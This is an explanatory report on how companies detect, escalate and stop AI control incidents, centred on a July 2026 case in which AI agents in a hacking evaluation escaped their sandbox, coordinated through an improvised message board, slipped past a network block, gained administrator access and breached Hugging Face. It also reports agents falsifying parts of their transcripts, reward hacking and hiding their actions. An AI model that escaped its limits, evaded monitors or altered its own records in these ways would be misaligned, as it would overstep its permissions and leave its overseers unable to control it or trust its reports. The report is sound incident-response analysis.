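# Slow decisions and failed handovers during a live AI control incident

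## What an AI control incident demands of the people handling it

In an AI control incident, AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits their operator set. An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Companies run large numbers of agents at once, many in training and testing. When the limits fail, people have to notice, work out what is happening, find someone with the authority to order a stop, make sure the stop takes effect, and then keep working in shifts until the systems are clean.

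In a hypothetical case, a monitoring tool at an AI company flags a test machine at 2:40 on a Sunday morning because it has started contacting other machines on the internal network. The alert goes to the on-call responder, the person on duty who receives urgent alerts and makes the first assessment. She sees that the machine is part of a test of hacking ability, where strange network traffic is expected. The AI agents may be doing what the test intended, or they may have gone outside it. The colleague who designed the test is asleep. Ending the run would lose four days of computing, and she is not sure she has the authority to do that.

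She can escalate, which means passing the concern to someone with more authority or different expertise. If the company decides that this is an incident, it will name an incident commander, the one person who directs the response at a given moment, whatever their usual rank. A mid-level engineer in that post can give instructions to a vice-president. By Sunday afternoon the commander will need sleep, and there will be a handover, in which one person or team passes responsibility and knowledge of the situation to the next. Responsibility can be passed on without the knowledge, so a new commander may have full authority but only a page of notes.

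### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026, three US agencies published a definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They were NIST, which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which helps defend civilian networks. The document concerns "super intelligence" agents, which means AI agents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a presidential order that September told federal bodies to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI".

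Under the agencies' definition, the agents' actions must be significant and uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed them. The actions must also compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight. Those limits can be implicit, so breaking an unwritten rule can count. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed and do not class the event as a control incident. That distinction is sensible for a report written weeks later but of little use at 2:40, when the responder cannot yet tell whether an outsider is involved.

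An event can meet the full definition even if it harms no outsiders. The press release for the same guidance (NSA, 2026) refers more loosely to significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. Someone working from the press release might leave out cases where an agent escapes a test, reaches nothing of value and stops. The full definition includes these cases, and a company should want it to, because it can learn from them when little harm has been done.

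The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An agent that looks for a way onto the internet and finds every route closed would ordinarily count as a near-miss.

Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight no longer constrains an AI system; it ranges from brief and recoverable to permanent. Experts disagree about how much of that range deserves the name. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use. Some, such as that of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of safety research priorities, require that there be no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models leaves room for recovery. Stix and her co-authors proposed three degrees, placed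 by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, human extinction being the example.

The upper limit for a deviation is set at the economic threshold that US authorities use for a national-level event. An incident could therefore occupy a whole company for a month and still count as a deviation.

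A control incident can happen without any loss of control. For example, an agent opens a forbidden connection, and a monitor resolves the incident by ending the run. The trouble starts when agents keep going after people order them to stop, or when nobody orders a stop because nobody has understood what the agents are doing.

### Knowing what is happening

Situational awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, an American engineer known for her work on pilots, set out these three parts in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She called them levels because each one depends on the one before it.

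Perceiving comes first, and means that the responder knows which machine and run are involved, what the traffic is, and when it started. Understanding means interpreting those facts together in light of what she is trying to protect. Traffic that would be harmless in a test that permits it is serious if the designer meant to seal the test off. Projecting means judging how the incident is likely to develop, for example which systems the agents could reach within the next hour.

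In the invented case, the responder has most of the first level but is stuck on the second, because the colleague who has the knowledge she lacks is asleep. Knowledge is often divided like this in technical work, where one person can read the traffic, another knows what it should look like, and neither can interpret the alert alone.

Decisions to stop depend heavily on the third level. What the agents have done by 2:40 may be trivial, and the argument for ending the run is based on what they could do by six. A responder who reports only what has already happened will therefore tend to understate how serious the situation is.

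Endsley's account describes a state of knowledge but does not explain how people come to lack it. An investigator who writes that a team "lost situational awareness" still has to find out which fact was missing, who had it, and why it never reached the person who needed it.

### Where the time goes

Decision latency is the time from the first available warning to the moment a decision takes effect. The clock starts when the warning exists, even if it sits unread in a log. Five stages make up the total:

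decision latency = noticing + recognising + escalating + deciding + taking effect

In the table each stage begins where the one above it ends. The minutes are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Stage | Ends when | Minutes (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | a person sees the warning | 20 |
| Recognising | someone understands what the signal means | 100 |
| Escalating | the concern reaches a person who may order a stop | 240 |
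| Deciding | that person orders the stop | 90 |
| Taking effect | the agents have in fact stopped | 30 |
| Total | | 480 |

Suppose the company buys a detector that is ten times faster. Noticing then takes 2 minutes instead of 20, which cuts the total from 480 minutes to 462, a reduction of just under 4%. A detector with no delay would save 20 minutes. If the company instead keeps an up-to-date list of who may order a stop and how to wake them, and this halves the time spent escalating, it saves two hours, a quarter of the total.

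If a stage takes a share *s* of the total time and the company shortens that stage by a fraction *f*, the total falls by a fraction *f* × *s*. Here, improving the detector cuts the total by 0.9 × 20/480, or 3.75%. Shortening a stage with a small share cannot reduce the total much. So a company needs to know each stage's share of its own total before it spends money, and it can only know this if somebody records how long each stage takes.

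A better detector can still help. If the alert names the run and the rule that the agents broke, the responder will recognise the problem sooner, and the time saved will appear in the second row of the table. But a detector that fires sooner because it accepts weaker evidence also produces more false alarms, which can lead the responder to spend longer on each real alert or stop believing the alerts.

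Adding the five stages together is a simplification, because stages can overlap or repeat. If an engineer prepares the shutdown while the commander is still deciding, the total time is less than the sum. A responder may also recognise only part of the problem, escalate it, be told that no stop is necessary, and start again a week later with a more serious alert. The total still counts from the first warning. Something like this happened before the July 2026 incident in which agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has reported that on 27 June on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that stopping the test was not required.

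### How it compares with a cyberattack

Most companies will first use the people and procedures they already have for cyberattacks. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked whether AI incidents are any different and whether existing guidance is sufficient. They distinguished attacks on AI, where the AI system is the object, from harm through misuse or malfunction, where it is the subject.

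The October guidance draws a similar distinction for control incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, computers or data. One event can be both. When the agents broke in, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. Other control incidents involve no computer break-in. The agencies' examples include agents that operate physical equipment without authorisation, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions. A company that sends every alert to its security team may be contacting the wrong people in these cases.

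Much of the work is nevertheless the same. Responders in both cases have to contain the incident, which means stopping it from spreading through measures such as ending runs, cutting network access or revoking credentials. They also have to save evidence before they wipe a machine and warn others whose systems may be affected. The agencies built their practices on NIST's existing cybersecurity guidance, and a company with a competent security response already has much of what it needs.

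The company also has an advantage over victims of ordinary attacks, because it owns the computers the attacker runs on. It can look up what the agents were told to do, and in principle it can switch them off. But the activity begins on the company's own machines, sometimes in a test designed to bring out hacking behaviour. Any trace of an outside intruder there is a sign of trouble, whereas agents are allowed to be there, so someone must work out whether they have gone beyond what they were allowed to do. OpenAI concluded afterwards that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. Each team may therefore assume that another is responsible.

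Stopping the agents also stops the company's own work. OpenAI stopped its evaluations and eventually all training of the model concerned. Ransomware victims often shut down their own systems too, so the difference from a cyberattack is one of degree, but they do not have to consider whether the intruder was doing valuable work. In a control incident, the people who understand a run best may well lose the most by ending it.

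The people handling an incident also have to decide quickly. The agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The eight hours in the invented example would have taken up well over half of that time. Agents work through the night and in parallel, so if a decision waits for a Monday meeting, they can keep working all weekend. The need for speed is no longer specific to control incidents, because outside attackers also use agents. In December 2026, CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, 2026). Companies may be able to justify faster decision-making on security grounds alone.

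The records need more care than in an ordinary investigation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of what the OpenAI agents did and how they reasoned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of them. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same work with the same title, writes that the reviewers did not see agents succeed in altering the master record behind the transcripts. The transcripts were also so long that the reviewers had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

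Security staff are used to doubtful records, because human intruders delete logs too. In an AI control incident, they also have a written account of the agents' reasoning, which is new to them. The account is valuable evidence, but the agents produced it, so an incident commander who uses it should know which facts are also supported by a source the agents could not tamper with.

### How far the evidence reaches

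Few AI control incidents are public in enough detail to show how people responded, though the misbehaviour itself is not so rare. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log such events systematically and open the most serious to independent researchers. But accounts of what an agent did usually leave out who received the alert, how they interpreted it and when they acted, which are the facts needed to fill in the table above.

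Even in the OpenAI case, the best available, METR's outside review concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, not the people handling the incident. OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. Information about the decisions comes mainly from OpenAI. Its report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company was still reviewing its response processes when it published.

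Much of the argument about delay and handover therefore has to come from inquiries into cyberattacks and industrial accidents, studies of hospital shifts, and research on decisions in a crisis. Whether a case from another field applies depends on what caused the problem there. A nurse at the end of a night shift may leave out a detail because it has become obvious to her. That cause isn't specific to medicine, and a tired engineer can be expected to do the same. Operators at a chemical plant may doubt an alarm because the last five were false and a shutdown would lose a day's production. The comparison with the on-call responder at an AI company is strong because the responder faces the same two pressures.

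Evidence from other industries is weaker when the cause or the remedy depends on something the AI case lacks. Nurses can generally trust that the patient has not edited the chart, but people handling an AI incident may not be able to trust that the AI has left their records alone. A rule that managers must assemble within an hour may be safe where a tank warms slowly, but that is no evidence that an hour is safe with several hundred agents at work. Findings about how people behave under pressure probably carry over better than time limits that suited another industry.

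Accident inquiries are also biased because they are held only after something has gone badly wrong. Nobody holds an inquiry when operators hesitate for three hours and the alarm turns out to be false, so the files make hesitation look more dangerous than it is on average. Readers can learn from the files how a delay arose and, if the time records are good, at which stage, but not how often the same delay does no harm. A company deciding how readily to stop its own agents would also want to know that.

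## The July 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, decision by decision

In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw one of the company's AI agents using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. On 19 July, about eight weeks later, OpenAI began the first stop that lasted. In between, its on-call staff investigated an alert and advised against stopping, its responders repaired a server that agents had taken over, and the company restarted the tests in which agents then broke into Hugging Face.

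OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, includes a table of events with UTC times. OpenAI's shorter account from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is more candid about the company's response.

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that restrict what an agent can reach. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, so OpenAI let agents install software through a package server, an internal machine that ran Artifactory and downloaded the software for them. Agents that were supposed to work alone therefore shared a server and a login to it.

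### Late May: one team sees the messages

On 12 May at 17:06, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get. It left a note on the package server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Over the following days, other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make the server forward their requests to the internet.

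Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not identify the team in either account, or say how serious the team thought the matter was or whether it told anyone. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board on 5 July. Somebody had noticed by the end of May, so the next forty days reflect a failure either to recognise the problem or to escalate it. If the researchers thought the notes were only a curiosity, they needed to learn what such behaviour can lead to. If they were worried but found nobody to tell, they needed a named contact they could phone.

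Meanwhile, training continued. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs for the model that led the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison drew up a chronology from OpenAI's August talk at Black Hat, a security conference. He reports that on 11 June the company began training a "highly persistent" model, which could reach the package server and the earlier messages. That description fits the model that led the break-in.

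So somebody had about sixteen days to close the board before that model started training with it in place. It is uncertain whether closing it would have prevented the events of July. OpenAI believes that the habit of improvising such channels also came from training with an official collaboration tool, and closing one server would not have removed that cause.

Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated research found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no connection with the July intrusion. This also looks like an AI control incident, at the same outside company and more than six weeks earlier, but OpenAI does not say when anyone noticed it or responded.

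### 27 June: the alert that did not lead to a stop

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. On 26 June at 20:15, agents working on these tasks gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a Saturday, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed.

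Responders traced the traffic to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

Their diagnosis was correct but incomplete. In Endsley's terms, they had perceived the activity and understood part of it. They apparently did not realise that the agents now had administrator rights, since OpenAI says responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. It is not public what they expected the agents to do next. By 29 June the agents were running their own code on the server.

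There is a reasonable case for the advice, since the test was meant to bring out hacking, the activity was inside the research network, and stopping would have meant losing work. But the responders had already established that agents meant to work separately were communicating through a channel nobody had built for them. The hacking test explained why the agents were trying to break into things, but not why they were cooperating or using a server outside the task to get around the network.

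The word "advised" also leaves open who made the decision. A manager may have accepted the advice, or nobody more senior may have considered the question and the advice settled it by default. Either way, the answer was no, and the agents continued for another week. OpenAI mentions no condition under which anyone was to reconsider.

### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

The agents' traffic brought the package server down late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident at 19:50.

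They then quickly took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was online at 01:16 on 6 July, 5 hours and 26 minutes after the incident was opened. It no longer had the weakness the agents had used to become administrators. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, the same day and resumed its own cyber evaluations on 7 July.

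The responders had treated the problem as a compromised server and rebuilt it, which cleared the message board as a side effect. OpenAI writes that nobody yet understood what the board and the internet access meant for containing the agents, and that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know the board existed. Yet the late-May team had seen it, and the responders of 27 June had identified it a week before the outage.

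Before the restart, someone who knew about the message board could have asked whether new agents would find another way out after the known one was closed. OpenAI was about to start more agents on the same tasks, and agents had been teaching each other for weeks how to get out. On 198 of the 898 tasks, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer. OpenAI's later analysis found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the July message board came from this group, so agents given them had a lasting reason to look for another way out.

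OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or what they checked. Its table lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on 6 July. Anyone watching could have taken the failures as proof that the repair worked. If agents made the attempts, as seems likely, the attempts also showed that agents were still trying to reach outside addresses after the restart.

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. The repair had held for just under 47 hours, and the evaluations had been running for at most about a day.

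### 8 to 13 July: no decision on OpenAI's side

On the afternoon of 8 July agents set up a new message board, this time writing their messages as the names of folders. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board by the end of 13 July, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They obtained the first secrets from its production systems at 04:38 on 11 July and ran their first command there at 16:07.

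OpenAI describes no alert and no decision from these six days. On 9 July its network controls blocked one agent from reaching the internet, and the agent then found a way around them through the package server. OpenAI does not say whether the block alerted anyone. The attack may have declined for reasons unrelated to the responders. METR's reviewers found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and they did not know why.

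All of this time counts as delay in noticing the incident. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used the software on many training runs but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That estimate is probably generous. OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so the test was easier than a live one. A page also only prompts someone to look. Two weeks earlier, on-call staff had looked at an alert and the run had continued, so an extra day of warning would have helped only if the people who received it had come to a different conclusion.

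### How Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, describes an intruder that moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. The company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Software that uses a language model to sort security signals connected several signals and flagged the compromise.

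Hugging Face published more detail on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That was 57 hours and 36 minutes after the agents obtained the first secrets. Neither the disclosure nor noze's summary gives the hour when a person first saw a warning or when someone ordered the cut. If "earlier this week" is meant literally, people recognised the intrusion on the Monday and contained it within hours, and most of the delay came before that.

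Noze reports that several layers of Hugging Face's defences produced signals over the weekend, but that the alerts did not get the priority they should have had, so nobody connected them while the attack was running. In the terms used here, the delay was in recognising and escalating. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen reliably that weekend.

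Hugging Face also lost some time, though it does not say how much, when it gave the attack logs to commercial AI models. Their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines and did in hours the work that it says would usually have taken days. It advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

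Hugging Face ended the intrusion in under three days, while OpenAI took much longer. This is weak evidence that Hugging Face had better responders, because it was dealing with an outside intruder and OpenAI was dealing with its own agents in a hacking test.

### 16 to 20 July: the two investigations meet

Hugging Face said in its disclosure that the intruder was an autonomous AI agent system and that it did not know which model was behind the system. According to OpenAI's report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Willison's chronology puts this contact a day earlier.

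OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise of its own server, in an environment full of agents, twelve days before that inquiry, so its staff could in principle have asked whether the agents in the news were theirs. The disclosure did not point to OpenAI in particular, and many groups could have run such a system. But Hugging Face's investigation also found the internet name of OpenAI's package server. Hugging Face told OpenAI about this on 20 July, and OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first found the name. Because OpenAI had inquired as a customer asking about its data, neither company had much reason to compare evidence.

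The alert that led to a stop came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, which was 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. It concerned unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. All three alerts OpenAI describes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend, though the company has not said how it staffed those days or where the responders were.

While the responders investigated, the agents kept going:

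- At 14:43 they had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, among them credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.
- At 15:59 they gained full control of the machine underneath the package server.
- At 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account.
- At 17:34 an agent solved the task the test had set it.

At 17:37, three minutes later, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

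OpenAI gives no times for what its staff did between 12:03 and 17:37, so outsiders cannot tell how much of those 5 hours and 34 minutes they spent recognising the problem, escalating it and deciding what to do. OpenAI says it stopped the evaluation shortly after investigating the alert, which suggests that staff spent most of the time working out what the alert meant. It later adopted a rule that gives responders 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false. If that rule had applied and responders had been paged promptly, it would have required a pause about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

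Responders worked through the night to clean up. They disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. At 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after the stop began, they deleted the account created the previous afternoon.

Later on 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen the same ones. The matching credentials, along with the server name and an outside account that both companies had found, showed that they were investigating the same incident. The companies made this connection through a routine warning about stolen credentials, after the public disclosure four days earlier had failed to prompt it. In its first statement, on 21 July,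 OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems and begun containment by the time the teams connected.

Reuters reported that OpenAI took a week to discover what its agent had done and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. The delay was a week counted from the end of the attack on 13 July, nine days from the first theft of secrets, and twelve days from the night the agents got back onto the internet.

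### 23 to 29 July: the last shutdowns

Some use of the models continued after the evaluation ended. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved, and OpenAI locked away the models' weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the break-in, and of models derived from it.

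On 28 July, OpenAI updated its first public statement to say that it had deactivated that model. The next day it shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model, from the same family. This checkpoint had been handling little traffic, which may be why nobody had found it earlier. The 28 July update can still be true, since it concerned only one particular model. But a version that staff should have counted kept running for six days after the report of 23 July.

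The 28 July update also mentions a few accounts on public services that OpenAI's models had accessed during other evaluations. It gives no response times for those cases.

### What the intervals show

The table gives the main intervals, calculated from OpenAI's times. The last row also uses noze's times. Where a source gives only a date, the interval is in whole days.

| From | To | Interval | Stage |
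|---|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board, 12 May 17:06 | A team sees the board, about 26 May | about 14 days | Noticing |
| A team sees the board, about 26 May | Security incident opened, 5 July 19:50 | about 40 days | Recognising or escalating |
| Agents gain administrator rights, 26 June 20:15 | Security incident opened, 5 July 19:50 | 8 days 23 h 35 min | Recognising |
| Alert, 27 June | Stop begins, 19 July 17:37 | 22 days | Recognising and deciding, then noticing again |
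| Security incident opened, 5 July 19:50 | Rebuilt server online, 6 July 01:16 | 5 h 26 min | Deciding and taking effect |
| Agents back on the internet, 8 July 00:06 | Alert, 19 July 12:03 | 11 days 11 h 57 min | Noticing |
| Alert, 19 July 12:03 | Agents have read 956 secrets, 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Harm during the response |
| Alert, 19 July 12:03 | Stop begins, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Recognising, escalating and deciding |
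| Stop begins, 19 July 17:37 | Last checkpoint shut down, 29 July | about 10 days | Taking effect |
| First secrets taken from Hugging Face, 11 July 04:38 | Agents' last recorded action, 13 July 14:14 | 2 days 9 h 36 min | Recognising and escalating, at Hugging Face |

The 22 days are counted from the first alert about this kind of behaviour to the first stop that lasted. The agents were not running freely for all of that time, because the package server was offline for part of 5 July and the cyber evaluations resumed only on 7 July. The runs that OpenAI stopped on 19 July were also later than the one that set off the June alert.

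The count could also start earlier. An agent's note asking other agents for help was arguably already a warning, and counting from 12 May gives 68 days. Counting from the late-May sighting gives 54. The June alert is the most conservative starting point, because by then a monitoring tool had called in responders, who had correctly identified what the agents were doing.

The final response, from the alert on 19 July until the stop began, took about 1% of the 22 days, so halving it would hardly have changed the total. But harm did not build up evenly. In those few hours the agents read the 956 secrets and took control of the machine under the package server, whereas for much of May they had done little more than leave notes. A company that worked only on shortening the longest interval, the weeks of unheeded warnings, would still be exposed to the harm agents can do in a few hours.

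The times in the table are also less certain than they look. OpenAI dates the agents' first confirmed full control of a program on an outside cloud service to 11:34 on 9 July. According to noze's report of Hugging Face's reconstruction, agents were running commands there with full control from 04:01, about seven and a half hours earlier. The two companies worked from different logs.

### Who knew about the message board

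By 5 July at least two groups inside OpenAI had seen the board, but OpenAI's leaders for detection and response had not heard of it. Information failed to pass between teams, since what the late-May team saw never reached those leaders. It also failed to pass between successive investigations, since the findings of 27 June did not inform the leaders' view of the compromise on 5 July.

Nothing published shows that a shift change went wrong. OpenAI does not say whether the same people were on duty on both dates, whether the June responders left a written record, or whether anyone opened it in July. Its wording concerns leaders, so a responder on 5 July may have known about the board and not thought it worth mentioning. OpenAI also does not explain why the people who had seen the board did not tell the security leaders. They may have thought it unimportant or assumed that the leaders already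 knew. METR's outside review did not cover the question.

The agents lost less information between runs. METR describes how the agent that started the main board later gave a newcomer with the same task a dossier of its research and explained what had and had not worked. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator rights. The later agents did not need to be told about this material because it was in a place they were bound to look. OpenAI's responders had preserved the old server's storage on 5 July, after weeks of agent activity there, but the leaders still did not know what the agents had been using the server for.

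### Could have, or should have

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter account it wrote "should have", and added that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early warnings had contributed to the incident. The journalist Sam Sabin was harsher, writing in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

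OpenAI's record includes both missed warnings and a warning it failed to act on. On 27 June a warning reached its responders, who understood a good part of it, but the run continued. From 8 to 19 July, none of the warnings OpenAI describes reached them.

The appeal to hindsight is most persuasive for late May. The team saw an agent using a board where agents asked each other for missing files. OpenAI describes what followed as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and it would be harsh to expect researchers to foresee that. Still, the forbidden internet access was worth reporting anyway.

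The objection that this judgement relies on hindsight is less persuasive for 27 June. The responders knew that day that agents were coordinating without permission and using a shared server to get around the network. OpenAI is now writing escalation triggers for both kinds of behaviour. The responders didn't need to know what happened in July to decide that a senior person should be told, although a senior person might also have let the run continue.

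Criticism of the 7 July restart depends very little on hindsight. Responders had just found that someone had taken administrator control of a server used by agents in a hacking test, and people at the company already had findings about those agents. To learn of those findings, the people approving the restart would have had to ask who had looked into this server before and what they had found.

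## Getting from a warning to an escalation

Two groups at OpenAI saw the agents' message board before the company's incident leaders knew it existed. Accident inquiries in other industries also often find that somebody had the warning and did not pass it on. Researchers who have studied such cases mostly describe competent people acting sensibly on what they could see. They give several reasons why people don't pass warnings on, and a company needs to know which one applies before it chooses a remedy, because a better reporting form won't help someone who is afraid to use it.

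### Warnings that fit no category

The sociologist Barry Turner read public inquiry reports to find out what organisations had known before a disaster. He began with three British cases: the colliery waste tip that slid onto the village of Aberfan in 1966, the collision at the Hixon level crossing in 1968, and the Summerland leisure centre fire of 1973. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) he described an incubation period, often years long, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about the hazards build up. People don't notice these events or don't see what they mean together. The information usually exists, but it is split among several organisations or comes from outsiders whom officials discount. Sometimes a more familiar problem, which Turner called a decoy, has taken up everyone's attention.

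Someone who sees an odd event has to decide what kind of event it is, because that determines who to tell. If it fits no category, it has no obvious owner, and doing nothing is the easiest course.

OpenAI has since found early events of this sort in its records. Agents wrote their first file to the package server on 20 April. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to use the server to reach the internet, and failed. Neither event caused harm, and nothing published indicates that anyone looked at them at the time. On 27 June the hacking test may have drawn attention away from the port sweep, since it explained it.

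Turner's evidence has the usual bias of accident inquiries, since he started from disasters.

### Odd behaviour that comes to seem normal

People may also see a warning, examine it properly and come to accept it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) concerns the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather.

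Engineers had first found damage to a seal in 1981, on the second shuttle flight, although the design did not allow for any. They analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, recorded the risk as acceptable and flew again. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Each step was small and documented. Vaughan studied the archives and interviewed participants, and she concluded that managers had largely followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives, as was popularly believed.

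AI researchers see bad behaviour often enough that they could get used to it. OpenAI says reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way nobody intended, occurs in all current frontier models. It adds that some shortcuts are desirable, which makes them hard to separate from reward hacking. Two months before the July incident, METR published a report on 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, the cases included sandbox escapes and attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

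Familiarity with such behaviour doesn't prove that staff had come to accept it. Vaughan's explanation requires people to see the deviation and approve it repeatedly, and OpenAI's account contains only one clear instance of this, the advice of 27 June. But guarding against such acceptance takes little effort, so responders should compare what an agent did with the written limits of its task, never with how agents have behaved recently.

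### Attention and control under threat

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton reviewed research on how individuals, groups and organisations react to danger in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They proposed that under threat, people take in less information and rely more on what they already believe, while control passes to fewer people. These changes push an organisation towards the response it has practised most, which helps when the threat is familiar but does damage when it only looks familiar.

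OpenAI's quick rebuild of the package server in early July can be read as a practised response to a familiar problem. Anyone who wanted to bring up the message board as a concern would have had to interrupt people who were busy and already had an explanation.

The 1981 paper synthesised earlier research and reported no new experiments. Later studies have given mixed results, and some organisations under threat search more widely or take more risks. The theory also applies only when people feel threatened, so it explains a crisis meeting better than a quiet Saturday when the on-call staff thought nothing much was wrong. An incident commander can guard against the effect by assigning one person to collect facts that do not fit the current explanation.

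### Release pressure

Complaints that OpenAI rushes its safety work predate the incident. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that employees felt the company had squeezed testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers were getting days for evaluations that had once taken months. Both reports relied largely on unnamed people. They also concerned testing before a launch, which is quite different from an on-call responder's decision about an alert.

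The connection with July 2026 is weaker still. OpenAI says it never intended to release the model that led the break-in. Any pressure to let the tests continue would more likely have come from a wish to avoid losing computing work and delaying research results.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI will accept delay. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes an OpenAI employee who was pleased that the company had taken down a "well loved" internal system for further testing, even though this slowed its own progress. After the incident, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Zvi also quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that training of the forthcoming Astra model had stopped for two weeks.

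These decisions were about problems the company already accepted as real. A responder with an ambiguous alert at five on a Sunday morning doesn't know whether her managers would be as patient with a pause that turned out to be unnecessary. For her to know, they would have to tell her beforehand, and she would have to see them thank somebody for a false alarm.

### What a false alarm costs the person who raises it

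Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study of silence at work. At least once, 34 of them had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen in a bad light, for example as a complainer. People probably have the same fear in an emergency, but the study is weak evidence of how often they keep quiet in one, because the sample was small and the interviews concerned ordinary office life.

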